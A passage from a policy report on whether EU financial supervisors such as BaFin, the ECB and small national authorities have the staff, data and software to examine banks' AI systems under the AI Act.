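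The German government acknowledged that the estimate is uncertain, because federal authorities had no comparable earlier work to base their figures on, and it expects to revise them. The estimate covers the amount of work, which BaFin could meet by hiring or by moving existing staff. For setting up structures and building AI expertise, the government allowed BaFin a one-off 142,693 minutes, about a year and a half of one person's time. That seems low for an authority that will have to judge language models as well as scorecards.

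BaFin's line in the costing also covers only working time. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator that will enforce the Act in most other sectors, gets €4.1 million a year for IT, training and similar costs of market surveillance, and €3 million to set up an IT system. The government wrote that market surveillance authorities need tools such as testing software or laboratories. BaFin, which is funded by fees and levies on the firms it supervises, will have to pay for its own tools.

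Other priorities compete for the same budget. According to A&O Shearman's *Bafin strengthens anti-financial crime and cyber supervision* (2026), BaFin announced about 30 additional posts in May 2026 for supervision against money laundering and terrorist financing, more than the government estimated for the AI Act. The Deutsche Bundesbank, which shares bank supervision with BaFin, is much larger, but its staff figure covers all its central bank work, including running branches that supply cash.

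| Authority | Number | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB Banking Supervision | 22 | People hired from outside for longer-term posts | 2025 |
| BaFin | just under 3,000 | All employees | 2024 |
| BaFin | about 20 | Posts needed for AI Act work, calculated from the government's estimate | March 2026 |
| BaFin | about 30 | Additional posts against money laundering and terrorist financing | May 2026 |
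| Deutsche Bundesbank | 10,333 | Core staff of the whole bank, in full-time equivalents | 2025 |
| Bundesnetzagentur (not a financial supervisor) | 33 | Specialist posts for AI Act work | March 2026 |

None of these numbers counts AI specialists already at work. The EBA's reviews give no headcount for any authority, so they do not allow a comparison with France, Italy, Spain or the Netherlands either. Total headcounts for those countries would have the same weakness as the Bundesbank's, because a supervisor with 1,000 staff and ten good modellers is better placed to examine a scoring system than one with 3,000 staff and two.

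### Why specialists are scarce

In the EBA's 2022 review, ten authorities explained why they had difficulty hiring. Nine blamed the labour market, citing a shortage of specialists or competition from other employers. Four mentioned pay and other terms of employment, and three said candidates had too little interest in the sector.

The low figure for pay is somewhat misleading, because an employer that finds too few candidates at the salary it offers has a pay problem even if it doesn't call it one. The German government estimated the cost of BaFin's AI work at €67.19 an hour, or about €107,500 a year for each post. This is the full cost of employing someone, so the salary is lower. Large banks and AI companies can pay an experienced machine-learning engineer much more, and a supervisor tied to public pay scales cannot match them for an unusually good candidate.

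Supervisors can offer job security, interesting access and the chance to work in the public interest. But banks value experience at a supervisor, so some of the people it trains will leave for the firms it oversees. To prevent conflicts of interest, the ECB temporarily barred one person who resigned in 2025 from taking up another job, and in six other cases it moved staff, reassigned their tasks or cut their access to information. Some turnover can help, though. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, aims to replace 6% to 10% of its staff a year, more than the rest of the Swiss federal administration, because newcomers bring current knowledge from the industry. That argument is strong for AI, since a specialist who left industry in 2021 has never worked with today's models, but turnover only helps if the supervisor can attract replacements.

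Hiring rules slow recruitment and narrow the pool of candidates. The German government assumed that staff in the senior grade of the civil service, which normally requires a master's degree, would do 99% of BaFin's AI Act work. A self-taught engineer with ten years' experience might be the best person to test an AI agent but not qualify for the grade. The rules exist partly to prevent favouritism, so supervisors cannot simply drop them for AI jobs.

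Supervisors are also competing with other public bodies for the same people. The German government warned of a foreseeable shortage of AI specialists and argued that splitting up market surveillance would make authorities compete for them. It used this argument to keep sensitive areas such as policing within the Bundesnetzagentur. Yet its own costing spreads AI Act work equivalent to about 74 specialist posts across BaFin, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal cybersecurity office and a technology agency for the security services. Giving BaFin responsibility for finance makes sense because it knows the firms, but each of the four bodies still has to find its own specialists.

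Budgets leave limited room to hire ahead of need. The ECB plans to spend at most €706.7 million on supervision in 2026, only 0.4% more than it had planned for 2025, because it has committed to stabilising its costs. It expects to use nearly all of the money, which it says leaves less flexibility for unexpected events. Most new AI specialists would therefore have to replace other staff.

Those other staff have new duties too. DORA has applied since January 2025 and requires supervisors to process reports of ICT incidents, collect registers of banks' technology contracts and oversee penetration tests. New EU rules on money laundering add further work. On a page about its strategic objectives, BaFin wrote, "Even 6,000 or more employees would not be enough." Six thousand would be twice its present staff. Public bodies have an interest in saying they need more staff, but BaFin was explaining why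 it has to choose between tasks.

BaFin's May announcement also promised more resources for supervising cyber risk. A&O Shearman linked this to new AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws and which BaFin had warned about earlier in the year. Better models therefore create work for security specialists who protect banks from attacks, in addition to the work the AI Act creates for specialists who test banks' own models. Supervisory staff who could do either job will probably go into cybersecurity, because the danger there looks more immediate in 2026.

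Cybersecurity rules also took effect earlier. The EBA attributed much of the progress in ICT supervision to DORA, which already applies, while the AI Act's high-risk rules start only in December 2027. The delay gives supervisors 16 more months to recruit, but also makes it easier for a finance ministry or a supervisor's board to put off paying for the posts.

### The resource reports that nobody has to publish

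Article 70 of the EU AI Act required member states to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on the resources of their AI supervisors. These reports are the closest thing in EU law to a census of AI supervisors, but neither the Commission nor the AI Board has to publish them.

The European Commission attached a reporting form to *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, its June 2025 letter to member states. Only one sentence of the form covers resources. In it, the Commission asks governments to report the "financial and human resources" of their national authorities and assess whether they are adequate. The form has no field for the number of AI specialists, and the Commission does not ask governments to list each authority separately, so a country could report one total for its data-protection authority, its product-safety inspectors and its financial supervisor.

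The form required more detail about the authorities that approve outside testing bodies. Governments had to explain how these authorities were staffed, including their expertise in IT, AI and law. These authorities have little to do with credit scoring, because providers assess their own credit-scoring systems. The questions about market surveillance authorities, which will check credit scoring, cover their legal powers and any departure from the default division of work, but not their skills. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready for AI Act*, reported a month later that the Commission had provided a detailed template for governments to assess the adequacy of their authorities. If the template was separate from the form, the governments that used it may have reported more.

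Many governments were also late in implementing the AI Act, and a government could hardly judge whether an authority had enough staff to use its powers before granting them. Marcelin (2026) noted in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, seven months after the deadline. Some of the others may have chosen their authorities without appearing on the list. Germany adopted its implementing law on 22 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

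Without public reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the EU's financial supervisors have 50 people able to examine an AI system or 500, or how unevenly those people are spread across countries. They have to rely on what authorities say about themselves, which may be biased in either direction. A supervisor answering a questionnaire may stress shortages to win a bigger budget. A government reporting to Brussels has reason to call its authorities adequate, because admitting otherwise invites criticism and pressure to spend more.

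The AI Board could reduce the problem by publishing, for each financial supervisor, the number of staff who spend most of their time examining models and the number of AI systems they examined that year. The next resource reports are due by 2 August 2027, four months before the credit-scoring rules take effect. Even if governments act at once on any gap shown in those reports, few supervisors could recruit and train a specialist in that time.

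## Smaller member states

The German government estimated that BaFin would need about 20 posts for its AI Act work, equal to about one in seven jobs at Finantsinspektsioon, Estonia's financial supervisor. Estonia has far fewer firms and does not need 20 people, but it applies the same rules, and examining even one credit-scoring system still takes a modeller, a statistician and a lawyer. A minimum specialist team therefore takes up the largest share of staff at the smallest authorities.

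### What a minimum team costs

Suppose an authority needs at least five people: those three, a security specialist, and a second modeller to cover absences. Five people would be 2.5% of the staff at an authority of 200 and 0.2% at one of 2,500. Finantsinspektsioon had 146 staff at the end of 2025, according to its *Yearbook 2025* (its accounts give 135), so five would be 3.4%. Those 146 people work in 17 departments and offices, from money laundering to accounting, with an average of fewer than nine in each.

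Estonia could afford a team of five, so money is less of an obstacle than these percentages suggest. Finantsinspektsioon spent about €70,000 per employee on labour in 2025, so five people at that average would cost about €350,000, or 2.4% of its spending. At the €107,500 that the German government allows for each BaFin post, they would cost about €540,000, or 3.7%. Supervised firms would pay for them through fees, and the authority ended the year with a surplus of €291,000 and net assets of €7.5 million.

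Keeping the team would be harder. Seven people left Finantsinspektsioon in 2025, about 5% of its staff. At that rate, an authority with one AI specialist would have about a 23% chance of losing that person within five years. AI specialists probably leave more often than other staff, which would raise that chance. An authority with 20 specialists could lose one and continue its work.

The team would also compete for resources with other work that is no smaller in a small country. Under DORA, Finantsinspektsioon receives reports of serious IT incidents and passes them on, where needed, to seven other bodies, including the ECB and the three European Supervisory Authorities. In 2025 it spent €1.19 million on membership fees for international supervisory bodies, eight times its training budget of €148,000. Its chair, Kerstin Pilt, wrote that in a small country its people "must all take on multiple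 roles".

### Small financial sectors and large ones

Among the small member states, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Croatia have small financial sectors that mostly serve domestic customers, while Luxembourg, Ireland, Malta and Cyprus have large sectors that serve customers across the EU and beyond.

In Estonia, the main problem is that the fixed cost is spread over few firms. Finantsinspektsioon supervised 146 licensed firms at the end of 2025, one for each employee. The number of firms is a poor guide to the workload, since 38 were insurance brokers, 41 were creditors (non-bank lenders to consumers), and only eight were banks.

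The host countries have enough firms to justify a specialist team but have to recruit it from a small population. Ireland has about four times as many people as Estonia, but its central bank, which supervises the whole financial sector, oversees over 22 times as many firms as Finantsinspektsioon. It is responsible for more than 3,300 firms and about 9,100 investment funds, according to its *Regulatory & Supervisory Outlook* (2026). Luxembourg has about half of Estonia's population, but in 2024 its central bank, the BCL, and the CSSF, which supervises banks, funds and payment firms, sent an AI survey to about 535 firms. The survey, published as the *Thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), did not cover insurers, which have their own supervisor.

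Host supervisors also have to oversee AI that companies build abroad. Among the Luxembourg firms that used AI or planned to try it, 55% relied on a data science team at group level, usually at the parent company, and only 3% had a team solely in Luxembourg. A CSSF examiner who wants to know why a model rejects an applicant may therefore have to question people in another country, through a subsidiary that did not build the model. The parent's own supervisor may be better placed to examine the model, but the CSSF cannot assume that it has.

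### What the surveys found

Several other small supervisors have surveyed their firms. Malta's MFSA surveyed 214 licensed entities for *AI Adoption in Malta’s Financial Services Sector* (2026), and the 96.7% response rate implies 207 replies. Estonia's Finantsinspektsioon received 65 replies to the survey it reported in *AI kasutus Eesti finantssektoris* (2025). The trade publication GRIP gives the main figures in English in *AI in Estonia’s financial sector in 2025*. Ireland surveyed its insurers, and the law firm William Fry summarised the findings in *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter of 2026* (2026), without a sample size. In Finland, a useful comparison because its population is close to Ireland's, supervisory staff published their results in *The use of artificial intelligence by financial sector actors* (Talvasto, Vaitomaa and colleagues, 2025).

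| Country | Survey | Firms' use of AI | Authority for high-risk AI in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 65 firms, March 2025 | 36% use it daily, 44% are testing it | Finantsinspektsioon, unless the state names another body |
| Luxembourg | 461 firms, mid-2024 | 28% have it in production or development, 22% are experimenting or plan to within a year | CSSF for the firms it supervises, unless the state names another body |
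| Malta | 207 firms, mid-2025 | 39% are testing or using it | MFSA, unless the state names another body |
| Ireland | Insurers only, findings published March 2026 | About 85% use it to some degree | Central Bank of Ireland |
| Finland | 83 firms, February 2025 | 73% use it or plan to within two years | Financial Supervisory Authority, under a 2025 bill |

These percentages are not comparable across countries, because the supervisors asked different questions of different firms. Luxembourg's figure is low partly because the CSSF and the BCL added fund managers and investment firms to the survey. Among the banks, payment firms and e-money firms they had also surveyed in 2023, 43% had AI in production or development, up from 30%.

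The last column mostly reflects the AI Act's default, which is the financial supervisor. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a mapping of 30 countries for the Irish research centre ADAPT, classed Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta as having centralised enforcement, and Ireland as sharing it among existing authorities. But it also classed Germany as centralised, although Germany gave finance to BaFin, so the label does not show which authority would check a scoring system at a bank in Estonia.

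The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Central Bank of Ireland as the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI in financial services. The government still had to pass a law to set up the national system, and The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* reports that the second-stage debate opened in the Irish parliament in 2026.

Finland's bill would have its financial supervisor check AI used for credit scoring and insurance pricing, as well as high-risk AI that public bodies use to decide who gets welfare benefits and public services, including healthcare. Combining this work makes sense in a small country, since a statistician who can test loan decisions for unequal treatment can also test benefit decisions. But the same few people would also need to understand social security law.

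#### How many systems need checking

Luxembourg's survey is the best guide to the caseload. Firms reported 402 uses of AI, of which only six were for credit scoring. If each examination took 960 hours, as assumed for BaFin, and the CSSF examined each of the six systems once every three years, it would need 1,920 hours a year, or about 1.2 posts at 1,600 hours each.

So Luxembourg would need only 1.2 full-time equivalents, but from at least three professions. The CSSF could employ a full team without enough credit-scoring work, or train staff who mostly do other work. The second option is cheaper and probably sensible, since a modeller can spend most of the year on banks' capital models. But someone who examines two credit-scoring systems a year gains experience slowly.

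The caseload may well be larger than six, because the figures date from mid-2024, exclude life and health insurers, and omit the 14% of firms that did not reply. Estonia's caseload is harder to estimate. About 30% of its respondents used machine learning, for purposes including judging creditworthiness. Estonia has 49 banks and creditors. If 30% of them had a high-risk scoring system, and Finantsinspektsioon examined each system once every five years, it would need about 1.8 posts. If all 49 had one, it would need about six posts, or 4% of its staff.

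Finantsinspektsioon could not use its survey to list those lenders, because it analysed the answers in pooled, anonymous form. Anonymity may have made firms more candid, but the supervisor would have to ask them again before it could examine any of them.

#### What firms got wrong

The CSSF and the BCL also asked firms to classify their systems under the AI Act. Of the six credit-scoring uses, firms rated three as high-risk and two as minimal or no risk, and had not classified the sixth. Firms also rated two systems for detecting fraud or money laundering and a model for calculating capital requirements as high-risk, although the Act exempts such systems. The CSSF and BCL concluded that firms seemed to be rating how risky a system felt to them, and noted that the Act had not yet entered into force when the survey began.

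All six credit-scoring systems were already in production, and two ran without a human in the loop. The survey did not establish what safeguards those two had. Three of the four firms that considered bias checks applicable to their credit scoring said they had them, but an examiner would have to determine whether the checks work, because a survey cannot.

Banks, payment firms and e-money firms also became less confident that their AI could be audited. The share of uses they rated good or very good for auditability fell from 81% in 2023 to 55% in 2024. The CSSF and the BCL suggested that the systems had become more complex and that firms had become more realistic. Both explanations are a problem for a supervisor with few specialists, because more complex systems are harder to examine and more realistic ratings mean that the earlier ones were too optimistic.

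#### What supervisors said about themselves

The surveys were about firms, and the supervisors said much less about their own readiness. The MFSA urged firms to build internal expertise and said the results would help it monitor AI and identify risks, but did not mention its own staff. Finantsinspektsioon surveyed its employees about using AI in their work, to help plan training and IT development.

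Talvasto and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the Finnish supervisor was securing the necessary staff for its AI Act duties and developing their skills. They also counted about 320 people working on AI development in the Finnish financial sector, with the largest teams at the three biggest banks. The industry body Finance Finland responded that the supervisor must have sufficient resources for the job. Its support carries some weight because firms pay for supervision and often complain about the cost.

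The Central Bank of Ireland has said openly that it is still learning about AI. One of its directors told insurers in September 2025 that it would aim to understand more deeply how they use AI, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Central Bank to watch AI use by insurers* (2025) reported. The law firm William Fry says the bank's priorities for 2026 include developing its own understanding of AI. In its 2026 outlook, the bank wrote that methods for assessing AI's risks to consumers, and for testing whether safeguards work, remain "significantly underdeveloped" compared with the technology industry's capabilities. It added that public authorities have a very small fraction of the leading AI companies' money and computing power for safety testing. BaFin has the same limitation, so hiring five specialists would not close the gap in any country.

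### The case that small authorities cope

Defenders of small supervisors can reasonably argue that these authorities oversee fewer and simpler firms, that one authority often covers the whole sector, that everyone knows whom to call, and that the ECB supervises the biggest banks. The evidence supports parts of this argument.

Small supervisors can reach their firms. The MFSA received responses from nearly every firm it surveyed, and the CSSF and the BCL received them from 86%, while the ECB's 2025 workshops covered 13 banks. With only six credit-scoring systems to review, the CSSF could correct the misclassified ones with a few phone calls. A much larger authority would have to issue written guidance and rely on firms to read it.

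Supervisors in small member states can also communicate easily with firms. The ABBL's *Artificial intelligence in finance* (2025) describes how Luxembourg's bankers' association and its fund industry association joined the two authorities in presenting the survey to more than 300 professionals. The ABBL's *Implementing the AI Act* (2025) describes a later session with the CSSF, attended by nearly 200 people, on how to apply the Act. Finantsinspektsioon's seminar on DORA drew about 250 people, well over one per licensed firm. Such meetings are a cheap way to explain rules, but supervisors cannot learn from them whether a model treats applicants unfairly. Close contact can also make it awkward for supervisors to penalise people they meet every month.

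The claim that small states have simpler firms is weaker, because a simple firm can use complicated AI. In Luxembourg, 75% of generative AI uses relied only on commercial models. The share of firms with no data science team had grown since 2023, which the CSSF and the BCL linked to ready-made tools that need little technical skill. In Finland, small firms had an average of one person working on AI. Irish insurers often buy off-the-shelf systems and report a shortage of skilled people, so the supervisor is recruiting from the same limited pool.

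Supervisors can judge only a firm's governance if the firm has a good validation team. A small lender with one AI employee, who may also have chosen the software, has nobody independent to check it. Its supervisor would have to do more of the testing itself, with fewer people. In Estonia, nearly 60% of the firms that replied had no AI strategy.

A single integrated authority spreads the fixed cost. In Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Ireland, the same specialists could work on banks, insurers and payment firms. Slovenia, Croatia, Cyprus and Luxembourg divide the sector among two or more supervisors, so each supervisor would need its own specialists or an agreement to share them. Integration can also bring useful data. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Annual Report 2025 & Annual Performance Statement 2025* records that 598 lenders report to the credit register it runs, which holds 5.6 million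 active records. If the law allows it, the bank could compare the scores lenders give borrowers with repayments across the market, though it would still need to obtain those scores.

ECB supervision helps less with AI than with capital, because checks under the AI Act stay national even for banks that the ECB directly supervises. In 2025 these were four of Estonia's eight banks. Estonian staff in the ECB's joint supervisory teams can learn from colleagues who see many more models, but the ECB does not supervise the 41 creditors. Finantsinspektsioon has some relevant experience, as one of the four precepts (binding orders) it issued in 2025 required a creditor to improve how it assessed whether consumers could afford to borrow.

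Small size has not stopped supervisors from doing technical work on technology risk more broadly. Finantsinspektsioon has a separate department for supervising firms' IT, analyses the sector's IT risks every year and coordinates tests that simulate real cyberattacks. In July 2026, the CSSF told Luxembourg's firms in *Evolving opportunities and risks in artificial intelligence and its adoption* (2026) that most of the many institutions it had observed scanned for security flaws too rarely and often fixed them too late. No authority from the nine small states discussed here was among the five with gaps to explain in the EBA's follow-up on ICT supervision, although those gaps concerned methods, not skill in examining AI.

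Small supervisors therefore seem able to find the relevant systems, explain the rules and supervise ordinary technology risk. It is less clear that they can test AI systems, especially generative AI, which accounted for 61% of the uses that Luxembourg's firms reported. For 40% of all uses, firms answered that checks for bias were not applicable, and most of those uses involved generative AI. The CSSF and the BCL thought that firms might be leaving these checks to the model's developer, and warned that firms may need to do their own. A supervisor could correct the credit-scoring labels with six phone calls, but testing a rented language model takes people, software and access that a team of five might not have.

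## Supervisors' data on AI use and their own tools

Supervisors need data on which firms use AI and for what, so they know where to send their specialists. The specialists then need software to examine the systems they find. EU supervisors have gathered a fair amount of data on firms' use of AI, and the ECB has built useful software for handling documents and spotting outliers. There is much less evidence that supervisors have software that can test a firm's model.

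### The Cambridge survey

The widest evidence comes from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge's business school. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 628 organisations answered its online questionnaires: 203 fintechs, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 companies that sell AI to the sector, and 130 authorities, mostly central banks and financial regulators. The Bank for International Settlements, the IMF and other partners commented on the questions and helped distribute them, but did not see the raw data. Participation was voluntary and organisations assessed themselves.

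When organisations rated their own progress with AI, 40% of firms put themselves in the top two stages, "scaling" and "transforming", compared with 20% of authorities. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* described this as firms adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors. But much of the gap depends on which firms and authorities are compared. The top two stages included 47% of fintechs but only 30% of traditional institutions. Among authorities, the figure was 33% in high-income countries, which include every EU member state, and 10% elsewhere. So supervisors in richer countries were about level with the world's traditional banks and insurers, although traditional institutions in those countries may be further ahead.

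These figures also describe how authorities use AI in their own work. An authority could have AI assistants in every department and still have nobody who can test a credit-scoring model. The questionnaire listed 28 ways an authority might use AI, but testing the AI that firms use was not among them. The most common use was detecting misconduct in markets, which 31% had deployed or were piloting. Another 24% figure covers inspections and other supervisory processes, where only 5% had got beyond a pilot.

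The centre also asked authorities what data they collect on AI in the financial sector. About 120 answered.

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| AI-related cyber risk | 13% | 43% | 44% |
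| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| Discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| AI-driven market correlations | 5% | 37% | 57% |

The last row refers to the risk that many firms' models react to the same signal in the same way, for example by selling the same shares at once. No single firm can see this happening, so authorities have to monitor it, but only six of those that answered collect any data on it.

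Six authorities also collect data on discrimination, although half of those surveyed ranked algorithmic bias among the top five risks of AI. Asking firms for this data would not help much at present, because 65% of responding firms said they do not monitor their models for bias. Some of those firms may have no models that make decisions about people, but many of the rest would have no data to send.

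Authorities explained why they have been slow to use AI themselves: 48% cited a lack of training, 47% a lack of talent, 46% poor or missing data, and 45% inadequate technology. When the centre asked what oversight of AI needs most, 79% of authorities chose investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments, which tied with clearer guidance for first place. Only 44% of firms and 47% of AI vendors chose that investment. The questionnaire combined tools, skills and test environments in one option, so it is unclear how many authorities want somewhere to test models.

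The survey is a weak guide to the EU. Only 35 of the 130 authorities operate in Europe, and some of those are outside the EU. The published list of participants includes the ECB, the EBA and 16 authorities from 13 member states, among them Estonia's Finantsinspektsioon, Luxembourg's CSSF and the Central Bank of Ireland. It includes none from Germany, France or Malta. The centre did not rank countries, and doing so would have been unwise. With 18 EU respondents, one authority changing its answer would move an EU percentage by almost six points. Authorities interested in AI were also probably more willing to reply, so the true figures may be lower.

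### What EU supervisors collect

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. According to its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a large majority collect data on how firms use AI, compared with 24% in the later Cambridge survey.

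Both findings can be right. The board's members come from the larger economies, while 79 of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge survey are in emerging and developing ones. The answers also depend on what counts as collecting data. Luxembourg surveyed its firms in mid-2024 and Estonia in March 2025, so either supervisor, if asked at the end of 2025 whether it collects data on AI "today", could fairly have said yes or no. Neither survey covers the whole EU. The board's EU member countries are France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, so its survey leaves out all the small states, and the Cambridge survey leaves out the two largest.

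As in the other survey, few of the Financial Stability Board's respondents collect data on market correlations. The data authorities do have are hard to compare, because some use the AI Act's definition of AI, some use the OECD's or their own, and a few have none. A lender that scores customers with logistic regression might therefore count as an AI user in one country and not in another. Authorities typically survey firms ad hoc, and most of the surveys are voluntary. The board concluded that monitoring was "still at an early stage".

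The ECB collects data on innovative technologies every year, one of the more regular arrangements among supervisors. Its newest figures are in *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), which it prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November. More than 90% of the banks it supervises use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI. In February, the ECB had put overall AI use at more than 85%.

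Nearly every large bank now answers yes, so the question no longer helps supervisors decide which banks to examine. They need to know about individual systems, such as how many applicants a system scores, who supplied it and when it last changed. Machado said that the ECB stepped up its monitoring in 2025 with dedicated data collections and targeted discussions with banks, and that it would look more closely at generative AI from 2026. The ECB also told every bank it supervises to submit an action plan by the end of October 2026 on the risks from frontier models, which make it quicker and cheaper to find weaknesses in IT systems. ECB staff are now reviewing the plans, which will help them judge banks' cyber defences but probably not the quality of banks' own AI.

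The three European Supervisory Authorities collect data too, mostly about how many firms use AI. EIOPA surveyed insurers in 2023 and found that about half of non-life insurers and a quarter of life insurers used it. The EBA includes AI in the questionnaire it regularly sends to a sample of banks. ESMA has searched investment funds' documents for mentions of AI use. This is cheap and puts no burden on firms, but it misses any fund that uses AI without disclosing it.

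Luxembourg's survey, described in the previous section, is more useful to an examiner because it recorded individual uses and their purposes. Any supervisor could copy it. The main obstacle is probably that European authorities are trying to ask firms for less data. In 2025 the ECB cut some of its data requests and introduced stricter rules for staff making new ones. It keeps a database of the one-off requests that supervisors send to banks, and will soon add those sent to less significant banks. This should spare small banks some duplicate questionnaires, but a national supervisor may find it harder to justify sending them a new one about AI every year.

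The AI Act will give supervisors some of the missing information. Providers must register most high-risk systems in an EU database, so after December 2027 a supervisor should be able to look up new credit-scoring systems instead of asking every lender. Older systems that stay outside the rules may not appear there, and the entries will include little information on how well a system works.

### How the ECB's tools work

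Supervisory technology (SupTech) is the software, including AI, that supervisors use in their own work. The ECB has published more about its tools than most European supervisors, and national banking supervisors can use those tools too. According to the trade publication PostTrade 360, Elizabeth McCaul, then a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote that the ECB had developed 14 applications and platforms in three years, with more than 3,500 users across the ECB and the national supervisors. Her figures probably date from 2023 or 2024, and they do not show how many users work at small authorities or how often they use the tools. Undated ECB slides describe roadshows and "SupTech champions" intended to get more supervisors to use the tools, which suggests that some had not started using them.

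*Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (Hoppe, 2025), an article in the ECB's supervision newsletter, describes how inspectors use Athena, a tool for working with text. A bank under inspection sends many documents, often in its national language, and Athena translates them into English. The inspector selects the relevant documents and enters a list of questions. Generative AI then answers from those documents and cites the exact source of each answer so the inspector can check it. The ECB upgraded Athena with large language models during 2025.

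OSICredit, in use since 2020, supports inspections of banks' lending. The bank submits a "loan tape", a file with details of each loan. A large mortgage lender's tape may cover millions of borrowers. OSICredit checks the data for errors and lets the inspector divide the loans into groups. The inspector then picks a sample of credit files to read, and can use machine learning to find the most interesting ones. OSICredit stores the inspector's conclusion on each file and adds up the results. Hoppe wrote that the tool has contributed to faster reviews and shorter inspections.

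Delphi is meant to warn supervisors early by putting market indicators and news about each bank on one dashboard, so that they can react if, say, a rumour begins to frighten depositors. In May 2025, Hoppe described alerts based on social media as something for the future. By October, the tool included social media, according to *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, a speech by Machado (2025) in Lisbon.

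The names of the other tools are less informative. Machado described Medusa, which the ECB's slides list as a "tool for internal models", as a place where supervisors and inspectors can search past findings and the measures that followed, and analyse them statistically. GABI generates regression models, which estimate how an outcome such as loan losses changes with other variables. Twenty candidate variables give more than a million possible combinations (2²⁰), so an automatic search saves a lot of work. It can also easily turn up patterns that are only chance, so users need to know some statistics.

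The ECB has begun to offer AI assistants for querying data and reviewing documents. *ΕΚΤ* (2026), from the Greek news site iefimerida.gr, reported in September that European banking supervision was turning to AI to compare findings and supervisory measures across the euro area. Such comparisons could be valuable when, for example, inspectors in two countries find the same weakness, but one orders a correction within three months and the other only writes a letter. A system that has processed both files could flag the difference. Small supervisors would gain most, because they see too few cases of their own to know what is normal.

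### What supervisors have gained

Heimdall, which helps supervisors decide whether a person is suitable to sit on a bank's board, has the clearest published result. It translates the candidate's questionnaire and flags possible problems. Hoppe reported that the average assessment took 109 days in 2023 and 97 in 2024, after Heimdall had come into wide use. He said only that Heimdall contributed to this 11% fall, and other changes to the procedure may also have helped. The figure measures how long banks waited, so it doesn't show how many hours supervisors saved.

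The ECB also runs more than 100 software robots for repetitive tasks. They complete some of these up to 15 times faster than people, though the average gain could be much lower. Machado considers better quality a larger benefit than saved time, since supervisors can read more and link more sources, but he did not quantify the improvement. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of authorities said they found it hard to measure the value of their AI.

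The ecbwatch newsletter *AI Principles* reports that banks complain in private about mistakes, glitchy interfaces and long waits for decisions, but it credits the ECB with taking the technology seriously.

The ECB (2025) said in *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* that it was using the gains from these tools to move resources to the most important risks. If some of those resources went to examining banks' AI, the tools would add to the ECB's capacity to oversee AI, even though they do no testing themselves.

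Other supervisors have built or are exploring tools for larger datasets. Inspectors at France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, use a tool called LUCIA to analyse large volumes of a bank's transactions when they check its defences against money laundering. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reported that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to possible market abuse. The authority's market monitoring takes in a billion rows of data a day.

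### Reading about a model and testing it

Suppose the hypothetical bank from earlier in this report sends its national supervisor 2,000 pages on its new scoring model. An examiner asks Athena whether the bank tested for unequal treatment of older applicants. Athena finds the right paragraph, reports that the bank tested for a gap and found none, and links to the page. The answer is correct and saves the examiner a day. But if the bank, like the small lender earlier, had too few older applicants for a reliable test, the result Athena reports is weak evidence that there is no gap. A good language model might identify the small sample if the examiner asked about it, but it could not determine whether a gap exists, because the bank's documents do not contain that information.

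The other tools have similar limits.

| Tool | What goes in | What the supervisor gets | What a test of the scoring model would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | The bank's documents | Translations, summaries, answers with sources | Evidence that the documents are right |
| OSICredit | Records of existing loans | Data checks and a sample of files to read | Original scores, rejected applicants, the model |
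| GABI | Data the supervisor chooses | Regression models | The bank's scores to compare them with |
| Medusa | Past findings and measures | Search, statistics, comparisons | New evidence about the model |
| Delphi | Market data, news, social media | Early signs of trouble at a bank | Almost everything |

OSICredit and GABI come closest to letting examiners test a bank's credit model. If the loan tape also included the score each borrower received at the time, an examiner could compare scores with repayments and measure the model's accuracy. With GABI, the examiner could also fit a simple regression to the same borrowers. If the regression ranked them as well as the bank's model of several hundred decision trees, the bank would have trouble justifying a model that nobody can follow. Neither tool would help much in detecting unequal treatment in approvals, because a file of existing loans leaves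 out everyone the bank turned down.

Tools like LUCIA offer another way to check a firm's system without a copy of it. Inspectors can run their own analysis on a bank's transactions and see whether it finds suspicious payments that the bank's system missed. This works well for money laundering because the bank holds all the transactions. In lending, a supervisor's own model would lack repayment data on rejected applicants, just as the bank's does.

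Reading tools also create a risk that Machado called "AI assessing AI". Banks increasingly use AI to draft what they send to supervisors, and supervisors use AI to review it, so a polished account of a bad model could pass through both without anyone looking at the model. The frontier-model action plans that banks submitted this autumn are an obvious place for this to happen. Machado suggested sampling raw data, checking banks' accounts against independent indicators, and questioning anything that looks too neat. All three take staff time, so a supervisor that buys a reading tool to employ fewer people may end up knowing less about its banks.

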